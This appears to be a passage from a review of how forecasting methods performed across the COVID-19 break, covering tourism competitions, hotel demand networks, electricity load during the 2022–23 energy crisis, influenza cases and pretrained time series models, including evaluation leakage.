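XGBoost performed best in both set-ups, but the three neural networks slightly outperformed LightGBM when one model was used for all products. A forecast of average sales had an error of 12.02, lower than the errors of N-BEATS and N-HiTS in the first set-up. Exponential smoothing had an error of 26.03.

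The tree models had an important advantage because they forecast one day ahead using all sales up to the day before, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. Hobor and colleagues report that the networks did no better when they also received daily updates, but give no figures.

The researchers don't give the dates of their data or mention the pandemic. The longest series has 1,124 days, so if the data end in 2024 or later, they begin in December 2020 at the earliest, after the first lockdowns. The researchers also removed products that were out of stock. This makes sense for measuring ordinary accuracy, but it excludes the cases that made sales so hard to forecast in spring 2020.

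## Tourism and hotels: forecasting when demand nearly vanished

International travel fell much further in 2020 than demand for electricity, gas or food. Buechler and colleagues put the average fall in electricity consumption at 7.6% in April 2020, whereas Asia Pacific received 17.3% as many visitors in 2020 as in 2019, according to Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Tourism forecasters also had to look further ahead than grid operators, because hotels and airlines plan by the season. In the two tourism forecasting competitions of the period, teams mostly fitted models to pre-pandemic data and then used judgement to scale the results, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of model affected the forecasts.

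### Closed borders

Kourentzes, Saayman and colleagues (2021) report in *Visitor arrivals forecasts amid COVID-19* that 72% of destinations had closed their borders completely by May 2020. For the five countries in their data that had already published second-quarter figures (Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand), they compared arrivals with a forecast that assumed no pandemic. On average, arrivals were 0.24% of the forecast. This is a geometric mean, which a few nearly empty routes can pull down sharply, but the collapse was still far larger than any in the electricity data.

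Governments decide when to reopen borders, and Kourentzes and colleagues point out that this decision need not follow the spread of the virus, because legislators weigh other things too. Past arrivals don't help predict the date either. Suppose a country with 100,000 visitors a month closes its border for eighteen months. During that time it records almost no arrivals, and the figure for the third month looks the same as the figure for the seventeenth. An adaptive model soon forecasts zero and is right until the border reopens, when its forecast is far too low. A more flexible model couldn't predict the reopening either, because the series contains no sign of its date.

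With arrivals this close to zero, MAPE is useless, so tourism researchers mostly use the mean absolute scaled error:

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecasts / mean absolute error of seasonal persistence on the training data

Seasonal persistence repeats the value from the same quarter or month of the previous year. If a country's quarterly arrivals used to change by 80,000 from one year to the next, a MASE of 2.5 means the forecasts were off by an average of 200,000 visitors.

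### The first competition: choosing a model on calm years

In July 2020, tourism researchers connected with the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* announced a forecasting competition. Three teams, named after Asia and the Pacific, Europe, and Africa, forecast quarterly arrivals or hotel nights for 20 destinations. *Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19* (Song, Li and Cai, 2022) describes the rules and results. The teams first forecast 2019, for which the figures already existed, and then made ex ante forecasts for 2020 and 2021.

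The Asia and Pacific team won the first stage with a stack of five time series models, whose error was 22% below that of seasonal persistence. A stack combines several models' forecasts using weights learned from their past performance. It resembles the expert aggregation used on French load, except that the weights don't change every day. The team's paper, *Tourist Arrival Forecast amid COVID-19* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2021), reports that stacking was more accurate and more robust, especially with five models.

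The other two teams tried neural or other machine-learning methods and dropped them. The Europe team chose a combination of four time series models, and the Africa team chose a form of exponential smoothing. The Africa team, Kourentzes and colleagues, published the errors of all their candidates on data from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The table shows some of these errors, each divided by the error of seasonal persistence, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

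| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing at several time scales | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| ARIMA | 0.78 | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Seasonal persistence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Extreme learning machine | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| ARIMA with economic inputs | 0.87 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Random forest | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
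| MLP | 0.91 | 1.42 | 1.19 |

An extreme learning machine is a neural network that is quick to train because only its last layer is fitted and the other weights stay random. Kourentzes and colleagues write that the machine-learning methods did better than seasonal persistence, but in their figures this is true only for forecasts one quarter ahead. Over all horizons, both networks and the random forest did worse than seasonal persistence.

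The shortage of data probably explains much of this. The series for Mauritius starts in 2011, so a model fitted in mid-2017 had 26 quarterly values. A network that used arrivals from 16 quarters earlier, the maximum allowed, had only ten complete examples to learn from. As precautions, the team trained 20 copies of each network and used the median, and it chose a plain MLP over a deep network because the data were so sparse. The result is good evidence against small networks trained on one short series at a time, but not against networks trained on all 120 series together, the set-up in which neural forecasters have done best elsewhere.

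### Exponential smoothing at several time scales

The Africa team's method fits exponential smoothing to the quarterly series and to totals over longer periods, such as a year. Annual totals hide seasonal patterns and most short shocks, which makes a slow trend easier to see. The forecasts at different scales usually disagree, so a final step reconciles them.

Suppose the quarterly forecasts are 20, 30, 40 and 20, which add up to 110, but the annual forecast is 100. A simple rule is to assume that the annual forecast has four times the error variance of a quarterly one, because it covers four quarters. The forecasts are then made to agree by minimising the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by the error variance of the forecast being adjusted. This raises the annual forecast to 105 and lowers each quarterly forecast by 1.25. Kourentzes and colleagues used this rule where they had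 too little data for their preferred method, which estimates the variances and correlations of the errors from the training data.

They reconciled the forecasts across countries of origin in the same way. For each destination they had total arrivals and arrivals from five countries, and they added a series for the rest of the world so that the parts summed to the total. This second step lowered the relative error only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.907. Economic inputs such as GDP growth did not help consistently, perhaps because the team had only annual figures.

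### Judgement as a multiplier

For 2020 and 2021, the organisers asked for a baseline forecast without the pandemic and for mild, medium and severe scenarios. All three teams used their best model from the first stage to produce the baseline, then adjusted it by judgement.

The Africa team's procedure is the easiest to follow in detail. Predicting every pair of countries in every quarter of 2021 would have taken each analyst 9,024 separate judgements. The team therefore divided the world into eight regions and asked each analyst to mark travel between every two regions as open (0) or restricted (1) in each quarter. Averaging the answers gave a number z between 0 and 1. The team adjusted its upper and lower limits, since even restricted travel leaves a trickle of visitors and open travel might not reach normal levels. The final forecast was

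forecast = baseline × w, where w = 1 − z in the medium scenario and w = (α^(1−z) − 1)/(α − 1) in the others

with α = 10 for the severe scenario and 0.1 for the mild one. If half the analysts expected restrictions, so that z = 0.5, a baseline of 100 became 24 in the severe scenario, 50 in the medium one and 76 in the mild one. On average over the 20 destinations, the team expected arrivals in 2021 to reach 34%, 58% or 80% of their 2019 level.

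The other teams used judgement differently. The Asia and Pacific team assumed dates for the start and length of the recovery in each scenario and drew a path between those dates, with a quick V-shaped rebound in the mild case and a long, flat L-shaped path in the severe one. The Europe team surveyed its members using the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds, and built an index of each country's exposure to the pandemic.

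### How the forecasts for 2021 scored

Song and colleagues scored the second stage on 2021 alone. The table shows the MASE of each team.

| Team | 2019 | 2021, mild | 2021, medium | 2021, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 1.00 | 7.47 | 4.41 | 2.51 |
| Europe | 1.18 | 9.10 | 6.09 | 3.35 |
| Africa | 1.16 | 9.68 | 6.93 | 4.29 |

Every team forecast most accurately under its severe scenario, and the team with the lowest forecasts won. The choice of scenario affected accuracy more than the choice of team. Moving from the mild to the severe scenario cut each team's error by more than half, while within any one scenario the best team's error was 23 to 41% below the worst team's.

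The average recovery a team expected explains nearly all of the difference in error. The two papers give this average for five of the nine forecasts. Forecasts averaging 34, 36, 51, 58 and 80% of 2019 levels had MASEs of 4.29, 4.41, 6.09, 6.93 and 9.68, respectively, so the error rose by about 0.12 for each extra percentage point of expected recovery. The forecasts at 34% and 36% had almost the same error, although they came from different teams with different models.

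Multiplying the baseline by a scaling factor also limits how much a better baseline model could have helped. Suppose arrivals in 2021 were 20% of normal and the forecast scaled the baseline to 58%. A baseline that is 5% too high adds 2.9 percentage points to the forecast, while the scaling is wrong by 38 points. A neural baseline with half the error of exponential smoothing would therefore have made little difference to the ranking.

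All three teams made their largest errors in Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Thailand, Malaysia and Mauritius, most of which kept their borders shut to ordinary tourists for much of 2021. In the medium scenario, each team's most optimistic forecast was for one of these seven: Mauritius for the Asia and Pacific team (45%), Singapore for the Europe team (77%) and Japan for the Africa team (72%). Governments that had kept the virus out had the most to lose by letting travellers in, even though their countries seemed safe to visit. Kourentzes and colleagues wrote that New Zealand would probably keep some of the world's tightest border controls until the virus died out or a vaccine was widely used. Their medium forecast still put its arrivals at 50% of the 2019 level, partly because their analysts judged whole regions rather than single countries.

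Song and colleagues report no persistence forecast for 2021, though one would have been hard to beat. A forecast that repeated the nearly empty second quarter of 2020 would have been about right wherever borders stayed closed. If arrivals were at 20% of normal, a forecast of zero would miss by 20 percentage points and a forecast of 58% would miss by 38. The scoring was also generous because it used each team's most accurate scenario, which nobody could have identified in 2020.

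### Portuguese regions: when a break changes the ranking

*Tourism forecasts after COVID-19* (Mueller and Sobreira, 2024) reports a forecasting competition between time series models on regional data from Portugal. Every model's forecasts failed in 2020, when the stable seasonal pattern of earlier years disappeared. Regions with a larger share of domestic visitors had smaller declines and smaller seasonal shifts, as one would expect if border rules caused much of the disruption. Some models lost much more accuracy than others, which changed their ranking, especially in the worst-hit regions.

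The paper discusses simple adjustments to the data that reduce the pandemic's effect when researchers evaluate forecasts afterwards. The abstract doesn't name the models or give the size of this effect, but a small example shows why adjusting matters. Suppose method A has an average error of 5 in normal quarters and 60 in pandemic quarters, while method B has errors of 8 and 50. If 25% of the test period falls in the pandemic, B has the lower overall error (18.5 against 18.75), although A is more accurate in the other 75%. Adjusting the pandemic values removes most of their influence, so A again has the lower error.

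The right ranking depends on its purpose. Adjusting the data makes sense for a hotel association choosing a model for ordinary years, but not for a researcher who wants to know which model copes best with a break, because the adjustment removes the quarters needed to find out. Even with unadjusted data, a model that loses less accuracy in a collapse may do so only because its forecasts were already lower, as in the tourism competition.

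### DemandNet: a network that receives the closure policy

*A Novel Deep Learning Model for Hotel Demand and Revenue Prediction* (Farhangi, Huang and Guo, 2022) has the best published result for a neural forecaster in this field. It uses daily demand, revenue and occupancy for hotels in eight American cities from 2013 to 2020, when occupancy ranged from 7.6% to 99.1%. The inputs to its network, DemandNet, also include COVID-19 cases and deaths, Google's mobility data, the state's closure policy, and fixed facts about each state such as population and number of hospitals.

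DemandNet works in several steps:

- A filter drops fixed features with a weak rank correlation, between −0.3 and 0.3.
- An autoencoder made of LSTM layers squeezes the recent data into a few numbers from which it can rebuild the original. These numbers serve as a summary of the series.
- A small multilayer network estimates how hotel revenue varies with the closure policy, which runs from 0 (open) to 1 (every county in the state closed), and with other inputs such as new cases.
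- An LSTM or a GRU makes the forecast, and an added unit called DemandCell adjusts it for the closure policy on each of the days ahead.

For each forecast, the network runs 100 times, each time with randomly chosen units switched off. The forecast is the average of the runs, and their spread is a measure of confidence.

Farhangi and colleagues compared DemandNet with exponential smoothing, ARIMA and two recent neural forecasters, a network that Uber developed for extreme events and MQ-Transformer, which can use information known in advance. The table gives the MAE by forecast horizon. The errors appear to be on rescaled data, and each is an average over six kinds of series, so none is for hotel demand alone.

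| Method | 10 days | 20 days | 40 days | 80 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 0.094 | 0.124 | 0.236 | 0.532 |
| ARIMA | 0.059 | 0.115 | 0.239 | 0.454 |
| Uber's network | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| MQ-Transformer | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| DemandNet with LSTM | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| DemandNet with GRU | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

At 80 days, DemandNet's error is less than a twentieth of ARIMA's, but the comparison isn't fair. DemandNet received the closure policy for all of the next 80 days, which no hotel manager knew in March 2020, while the classical methods received only the past values of the series. Farhangi and colleagues say that ARIMA and exponential smoothing can't use additional inputs, but standard extensions of both can, and the Africa team used these extensions in the tourism competition.

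Knowing the policy in advance greatly improves forecasts. Suppose demand is 100 when hotels are open and 30 during a closure. A linear regression with one closure indicator forecasts both levels correctly if it is given the closure dates. An ARIMA model without the dates misses by 70 when the closure begins and again when it ends. Comparing the two models therefore mostly measures the effect of having the dates.

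The classical methods may also have had poor settings. Exponential smoothing had an average error of 0.532 at 80 days. If the researchers rescaled the data to run from 0 to 1, as is common, a constant forecast of 0.5 would have done better, because it could never miss by more than 0.5. A likely cause is that the model fitted a trend during a steep fall or rise and then extended it for 80 days. A persistence forecast would have shown how much of the gap was due to such settings, but the study did not include one.

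The comparison with the other networks is more informative, because they received the same selected features as DemandNet. At 80 days, DemandNet with a GRU had an error 45% lower than MQ-Transformer's, which Farhangi and colleagues attribute to DemandNet's use of the closure policy. They also found that closures had a larger negative effect on hotel demand and revenue than case counts or mobility did.

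The dates are also a problem. The researchers used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If they had split the eight years of daily data by date, the training set would have ended in spring 2019, and the network could not have learned the effect of closures. They write that it learned the impact of COVID-19 from the training set, so that set must have included pandemic days, and the test days may have come from the same months.

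A second experiment avoids part of this problem. Farhangi and colleagues withheld all data from four randomly chosen states and forecast them with a network trained on the others. The errors were 2.5 to 2.8 times as large at both 10 and 80 days, but the MAE of about 0.055 at 80 days is still good for states absent from the training data. However, the training data included other states' closures that same spring, so the network had to transfer a known effect to a new place, much as the French researchers did with Italian data. The French researchers had only a week's notice, whereas DemandNet was trained on data from the whole period. Farhangi and colleagues did not run the other methods on the withheld states, so this experiment can't be used to rank the methods.

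DemandNet is probably most useful for questions such as "what if the state closes again for a month?" A manager can enter a policy and get the expected demand, but someone still has to guess what the government will do. This is a scenario forecast like those in the tourism competition, with a neural network instead of the analysts' multiplier.

### The return of Chinese travellers

By 2023, China had lifted its travel restrictions, and forecasters now had to predict how quickly its tourists would return. The call for entries to a second competition, the International Institute of Forecasters' *Tourism Forecasting Competition amid COVID-19 Round II*, said that teams in the first one had not made full use of machine learning and deep learning, and invited teams to use any method and any public data. The organisers supplied data on arrivals from China in 20 destinations up to February 2023.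 Teams had until 31 July to submit monthly forecasts for August 2023 to July 2024, again with three scenarios.

Twenty-four teams entered the competition. According to *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (2026), combinations of models were generally more accurate than single models, and explanatory indicators improved the forecasts. The paper's abstract gives no separate result for neural networks, so the effect of the organisers' invitation is unclear. Two detailed accounts of forecasts for this task include neural networks, both times in combination with other methods.

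Li and Ruan (2026) report in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement* that their method came first for point forecasts and third for prediction intervals. They estimated arrivals at the start and end of the recovery, then drew a curve between them. For the start, June 2023, they used searches on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, and the number of direct flights. For the end, July 2024, they forecast arrivals as if the pandemic had never happened and multiplied the result by a recovery coefficient. The curve was the average of a straight line, a quadratic curve and an S-shaped curve, with the usual seasonal pattern added.

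The forecasts that assumed no pandemic came from 13 models, one of them a small neural network that uses past arrivals. On data from 2018 and 2019, the network had a MASE of 1.33, compared with 0.95 for exponential smoothing, 1.22 for ARIMA and 1.46 for seasonal persistence. A stack of the models had a MASE of 0.54, but Li and Ruan seem to have fitted its weights on the same two years, which would make its error look too low. A simple average of the models, which has no weights to fit, had a MASE of 0.95.

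They set the recovery coefficient by judgement. Each destination received a score from 1 to 5 for its travel policy, its distance from China and its recovery so far, and the coefficient was

r = 0.45 + 0.10 × average score

Canada, for example, had an average score of 2.0, so its forecast for July 2024 was 65% of the level without a pandemic. Li and Ruan obtained the formula by fitting a line through three destinations whose coefficients they had chosen. They say the procedure rests on measurable factors "rather than subjective judgment", but the scores and the three coefficients are also judgements.

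Here too, accuracy depended mostly on judgement. The average MASE was 2.25 with the recovery coefficient and 3.68 without it. Seasonal persistence, which repeated months when hardly anyone could leave China, had an error of 3.18. Without the coefficient, then, the 13 models and the curves would have done worse than this very weak benchmark.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Chinese Outbound Tourism Recovery*, relied on experts even more. They fitted ten models, including an MLP and an extreme learning machine, and five specialists picked the most plausible forecasts for each destination. The researchers averaged the chosen forecasts, then adjusted them using a survey of 129 people from universities, government and the travel trade. The specialists chose the extreme learning machine for 10 of the 20 destinations, more often than ARIMA with or without economic inputs, and never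 chose the MLP. They chose only a regression with changing coefficients more often, for 12 destinations. This gives neural networks some support, but the choices reflect what five people found plausible rather than measured accuracy.

The table gives the average MASE over the 20 destinations.

| Forecast | MASE, August 2023 to July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.25 |
| Li and Ruan | 2.15 |
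| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.42 |
| Persistence | 2.49 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.82 |
| Seasonal persistence | 3.18 |

The first two rows shouldn't be read as competition rankings, because both papers appeared after the results were known and Li and Ruan's error varies between 2.15 and 2.25 within their paper. The classical benchmarks in the lower rows had only arrivals up to February 2023, when travel had barely resumed, and their forecasts stayed close to that level. The two research teams knew that the border was open and could follow flights, visa rules or searches into the summer. Because of this difference in information, the lower rows don't show that classical methods are bad at forecasting recoveries.

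Where travellers did not come back, the simple methods had much lower errors. Li and Ruan's method had a MASE of 7.85 for Taiwan, against 0.35 for persistence. They had given Taiwan a recovery coefficient of 0.6, although China had suspended permits for individual travel there in 2019 and had not restored them. The results were similar for Hawaii (4.79 against 0.55) and Cambodia (5.05 against 0.52), and these three destinations account for 41% of the method's total error. Li and Ruan count 14 destinations where their method had the lowest error, but their published figures show 13, since Cambodia isn't one of them.

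Forecasters also had to use judgement in choosing extra data. For February to June 2023, forecasts based on Baidu searches had an average MASE of 1.62, compared with 2.79 for forecasts based on flights. The flight-based forecasts did worst for the Maldives, with an error of 11.26, compared with 1.48 for the search-based ones. Li and Ruan suspect that airlines restored their flights before they could fill the seats.

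The 80% prediction intervals were much too narrow. They were averages of the intervals from twelve models, excluding the neural network, which doesn't produce any. Across the 20 destinations, they contained actual arrivals in an average of only about 53% of months, and in none for Hong Kong and Turkey. The models estimated uncertainty from data before 2020, which included no pandemic border closures, and the intervals didn't account for possible error in the recovery coefficient.

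## Later tests: the 2022–23 energy crisis, influenza, and pretrained models

In the winter of 2022–23, French electricity demand fell about 10% below its historical trend. The war in Ukraine and maintenance problems at nuclear plants had pushed power prices to a record by the end of the summer. Tests on that winter can show whether methods that did well in the lockdowns also cope with a break that has a different cause. Researchers have since run related tests on influenza cases and on newer neural forecasters trained in advance on a huge collection of series.

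### French electricity in the energy crisis

Doumèche and colleagues tested twelve methods on half-hourly French load from September 2022 to February 2023, with training data from January 2013 until the test began. The inputs were past load, temperature and the calendar, but not the price of electricity, so past load was the models' only information about the fall in demand. Two of the methods were versions of their own additive kernel model, one with fixed effects and one whose effects change slowly as new data arrive. They had also run this model on the data from the 2021 competition.

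| Method | MAPE, all days | MAPE, without holidays | RMSE, all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous day's load | 5.5% | 5.0% | 4.0 GW |
| Boosted GAM | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.6 GW |
| GAM | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.3 GW |
| Random forests | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5 GW |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.4 GW |
| GAM, static Kalman filter | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.1 GW |
| Kernel model, fixed | 3.0% | 2.3% | 2.0 GW |
| GAM, dynamic Kalman filter | 1.9% | 1.6% | 1.4 GW |
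| VIKING | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.5 GW |
| Expert aggregation | 1.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 GW |
| Kernel model, updated | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.1 GW |

(The table leaves out a second version of the random forests, which had a MAPE of 3.0%.)

The four methods at the bottom, which all adapt quickly, had roughly half the error of most of the others. Updating the effects cut the kernel model's MAPE from 3.0% to 1.5%, and the dynamic Kalman filter cut the GAM's from 3.5% to 1.9%, while the static filter again helped little. In the later weeks of the 2020 lockdown, the fixed and filtered GAMs of Obst and colleagues had errors of 3.12% and 1.89%, so adapting helped about as much in both crises.

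The fixed models forecast poorly even though their training data included the lockdowns. One earlier break in nearly ten years of data was not enough for them to forecast the next one well. They still captured part of the fall because the previous day's load was among their inputs. A forecast that followed the historical trend would have been about 11% too high.

To set how fast the effects in their updated model could change, Doumèche and colleagues minimised its error from 1 April to 1 June 2020, during the first lockdown. Forecasters normally tune on the months just before the test, but those months contained no comparable break. Anyone could have made the same choice in September 2022, so it does not rely on knowing the outcome. But it may explain part of the model's lead over VIKING if the developers of the rival methods tuned them on calmer data. The two models' MAPEs differ by 0.3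 points, and each has a standard error of about 0.1.

The benchmark confirms that updating a classical model after a break helps. None of the twelve methods was a neural network, so the results do not show whether a neural forecaster with the same updates would have done better or worse than 1.5%.

### Influenza after the pandemic

*Predicting influenza in the post-COVID era* (Din, Woldegerima and Wu, 2026) compared three neural networks with simple and classical methods for forecasting monthly laboratory-confirmed influenza cases in Ontario, Canada, across a break caused by the pandemic. The study forecasts disease incidence rather than demand, and an epidemic, unlike a country's electricity load, can grow tenfold in weeks. It is still useful here because it includes the persistence forecast that many of the demand studies lack.

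Influenza almost disappeared under the COVID-19 restrictions, then returned with larger and less regular peaks. Din and colleagues trained the models on data from January 2014 to July 2017, chose their settings using the next three years, and tested them on August 2022 to November 2025. They left out August 2020 to July 2022, when there were hardly any cases. Each network forecast the next month's cases from the previous 12 months of cases and average temperatures.

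| Method | MAE (cases) | RMSE (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence (last month) | 1,448 | 2,359 |
| Random forest | 1,624 | 2,683 |
| Seasonal ARIMA with temperature | 1,716 | 2,703 |
| GRU | 1,663 | 2,822 |
| Same month of last year | 1,590 | 2,830 |
| Transformer | 2,164 | 2,941 |
| LSTM | 1,757 | 2,974 |

Persistence had the lowest error on both measures. The networks forecast the timing of the winter peaks fairly well but underestimated their height, even though Din and colleagues had designed the training loss to give more weight to months with many cases. This was the main reason the networks' RMSEs were 20 to 26% higher than that of persistence. The networks could have copied the persistence forecast, since last month's cases were one of their inputs, but they had learned to rely on that input too little.

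They attribute the failure to the change in influenza after the pandemic. The shortage of training data may matter just as much. The 43 training months yield only 31 examples with a full 12-month input window, while an LSTM layer of 64 units with two inputs has about 17,000 weights. Training also made only 150 small adjustments to those weights. The tables give errors for the years after the pandemic but not before it, so persistence may have beaten the networks in normal seasons too.

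The networks were also five years out of date when the test began. Din and colleagues used the data from August 2017 to July 2020 only to choose settings, and they didn't retrain the networks during the test. Persistence, by definition, updates every month. The test contains only three full winters, so a few peaks largely determine the RMSE. The significance tests compare the networks with one another over repeated training runs, so they don't show whether persistence would win again in other winters.

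Pretraining may help with such short series, because the network learns from other data first. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports that the pretrained model of the same name forecast respiratory infections in Europe about as well as the combined forecast of specialised teams at short horizons, and better at longer ones. These results can't be compared with the Ontario figures, because they use a different disease measure and don't report the return of influenza after 2020 separately.

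### How a pretrained model forecasts a new series

Pretrained forecasting models, also called time series foundation models, can forecast a new series from its recent values without further training, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. Developers train each model once on a large collection of series from many fields. Well-known examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM, Salesforce's Moirai and Nixtla's TimeGPT. Salesforce trained the second version of Moirai on 36 million series with about 295 billion observations.

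The original Chronos treats forecasting like predicting the next word of a text:

- It rescales the recent values, so that large and small series look alike.
- It sorts each rescaled value into one of a fixed set of intervals, and the number of the interval serves as a "word", or token.
- A transformer, the type of network used in language models, gives a probability for each possible next token.
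- The program draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the step until it reaches the end of the forecast period. Many such runs give a range of possible futures.
- It converts the tokens back to the original units.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −log(probability given to the token that came next). A probability of 0.5 for the right token adds 0.69 to this loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. Several newer models, including Chronos-Bolt and Moirai-2, output percentiles directly instead of drawing random samples.

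Such a pretrained model is offline, but its training data contain many sudden falls and rises, which gives it an advantage over an LSTM trained on one calm series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, mentions a theory from outside forecasting that such networks behave as if they applied Bayes' rule to their input. Suppose demand falls from 100 to 70, and in the training data three quarters of such falls lasted while the rest reversed at once. After a single observation at 70, the best forecast of the mean is 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 100 = 77.5. A few more observations at 70 rule out an immediate reversal, and the forecast moves to 70. This adjustment takes no retraining, but it works only if the breaks in the training data resemble the new one.

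These models have had mixed results on ordinary data. On GIFT-Eval, a collection of test series from seven fields, all three pretrained models in the review had lower errors than every statistical or neural method listed with them. But *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found average errors of 7.7% to over 14% on solar, wind and load series, and judged them far too high for running a grid unless the models were trained further. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) reports that accuracy depends heavily on how closely a new series resembles the training data, which is a likely reason for such differences.

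*TS-Fault* (2026) tested how well 21 models forecast when the structure of a series breaks. On clean data, the pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the better ones, with mean squared errors of 0.52 to 0.68. When faults disrupted patterns such as the regular cycle, their errors rose to between 153 and 166, the highest of all 21. The proposed explanation is that these models keep forecasting the regular patterns they learned in pretraining. But the faults were probably much more severe than a lockdown. If the data were standardised, as is usual in such benchmarks, an error of 160 means that forecasts typically missed by more than 12 standard deviations.

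### Texas electricity in March and April 2020

*Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) is the closest test of pretrained models on demand during the pandemic. It uses hourly load on the grid that serves about 90% of Texas's demand. The models were Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and TinyTimeMixer, a small pretrained network without a transformer. Each received only past load, with no weather or calendar data. The table below compares them with Prophet, a classical model that Simeone refitted to the same stretch of data before every forecast.

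The table gives the MASE for forecasts of the next 24 hours made from the previous 512 hours (about three weeks). The errors are scaled by the average change from one week to the next within those three weeks.

| Period | Chronos-Bolt | Chronos-2 | Moirai-2 | TinyTimeMixer | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal summer | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.378 | 0.456 | 0.653 |
| March–April 2020 | 0.308 | 0.290 | 0.319 | 0.452 | 0.657 |
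| Winter Storm Uri, February 2021 | 0.930 | 0.879 | 0.861 | 1.216 | 1.498 |
| Holidays | 1.076 | 0.864 | 0.894 | 1.487 | 1.224 |

During the lockdown, three of the pretrained models had errors 10 to 16% lower than in a normal summer and about half of Prophet's. Simeone attributes the improvement to more predictable commercial demand. The season is a simpler explanation and at least as likely. Spring in Texas is mild, so air conditioning causes fewer swings in demand than in summer, which helps a model without weather data in any year.

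The other explanation is that the MASE divides a forecast's error by the average week-on-week change in the input, which a lockdown can increase. Suppose load normally changes by 2,000 MW from one week to the next, and a lockdown lowers it by 6,000 MW at the start of the last week of a three-week input. The two week-on-week changes are then about 2,000 MW and 6,000 MW, so the average doubles to 4,000 MW, and a forecast with the same error in megawatts has half the MASE. The ranking of the models is unaffected, because their errors are all divided by the same number, but the fall in MASE is weak evidence of how well they performed during the lockdown.

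The test also includes few forecasts made just as demand broke from its usual pattern. Simeone took seven separate windows from each main test period, and in most of the April ones the three weeks of input would already have contained lockdown data, so the models only had to continue an existing pattern. Simeone puts the fall in Texan demand at 15–20%, more than twice the international average that Buechler and colleagues found for April 2020. If the true fall was closer to that average, the task was even easier.

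Prophet is a weak baseline because it fits a smooth curve to the past three weeks and has no term for yesterday's load. Simeone also ran a seasonal ARIMA model. Averaged over the summer, winter and pandemic tests, its MASE with 24 hours of data was 15.1, compared with 0.55 for Chronos-Bolt, because a daily cycle can't be estimated from one day. With 12 weeks of data, its MASE was 0.37, not far above the 0.31 to 0.33 of the three best pretrained models. For three weeks of data, Simeone gives two different figures, 0.68 and 0.52. Grid operators have years of data, as well as temperatures, but the study includes no GAM or Kalman filter that could use them.

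The errors of all five models more than doubled during Winter Storm Uri, when extreme cold drove up demand for heating and the grid operator then cut off customers to prevent a collapse. A model without weather data could not have predicted the cold, and load during the power cuts no longer reflected demand, just as sales did not when shelves were empty in 2020. The pretrained models' errors were still 19 to 43% lower than Prophet's.

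### Growth rates in New Zealand

There appear to be no comparable tests on retail or travel series that span March 2020. The nearest economic study is of output. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) forecasts the annual growth rate of New Zealand's GDP and of three sectors, one quarter ahead. It compares versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimeGPT with persistence and an automatically selected ARIMA model, and reports results for 2020 to 2022 separately.

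Moirai did best by a wide margin. In goods-producing industries, the mean absolute error in those three years was 11.13 percentage points for persistence, 8.73 for ARIMA and 2.73 for the medium-sized version of Moirai. The three versions of Moirai beat ARIMA significantly in 8 of 12 comparisons, while Chronos and TimeGPT did not beat it significantly. No model beat persistence significantly in any sector, though with only 12 quarters even a large difference may not be statistically significant.

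Jetwiriyanon and colleagues conclude that Moirai is resilient to shocks, but its results in calm years cast doubt on this. From 2017 to 2019, its error in the same industries was 0.30 points, against 1.19 for persistence. Its error was about 75% lower than that of persistence in both periods, which doesn't look like faster adaptation to a break. It is also hard to see how past growth rates alone could have predicted the first lockdown quarter. The researchers acknowledge that the models' training data may have included series from this field. If Moirai was trained on these growth rates or closely related ones, its lead may come partly from memorization.

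### When the training data include the shock

Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, distinguish two forms of this problem, which they call information leakage. In direct leakage, the test series itself was in the training data. They traced the use of 401 datasets in the papers on 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of them. For example, a well-known Australian electricity dataset was used to train Lag-Llama and to test the zero-shot accuracy of Chronos and TimesFM.

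Indirect leakage occurs when the training data include related series from the same dates. A model trained on Italian and French load up to the end of 2020 has information about how demand fell and recovered that spring, even if its training data include nothing from Texas. No forecaster had this information in March 2020. Most tests of pretrained models split the data by series, which doesn't remove this leakage.

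To measure the effect, Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small transformer and had each forecast the American S&P 500 stock index through the crash of early 2020. Both were trained on seven other stock indices and on unrelated series, but not on the S&P 500 itself. The stock data ended in December 2019 for one version and in December 2020 for the other. Until 1 May, the average error was about 217 index points without the 2020 data and about 190 with them, a reduction of 12%. After that, the errors were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. The 2020 data helped in eight of ten training runs, although only seven of the 484 training series were stock indices.

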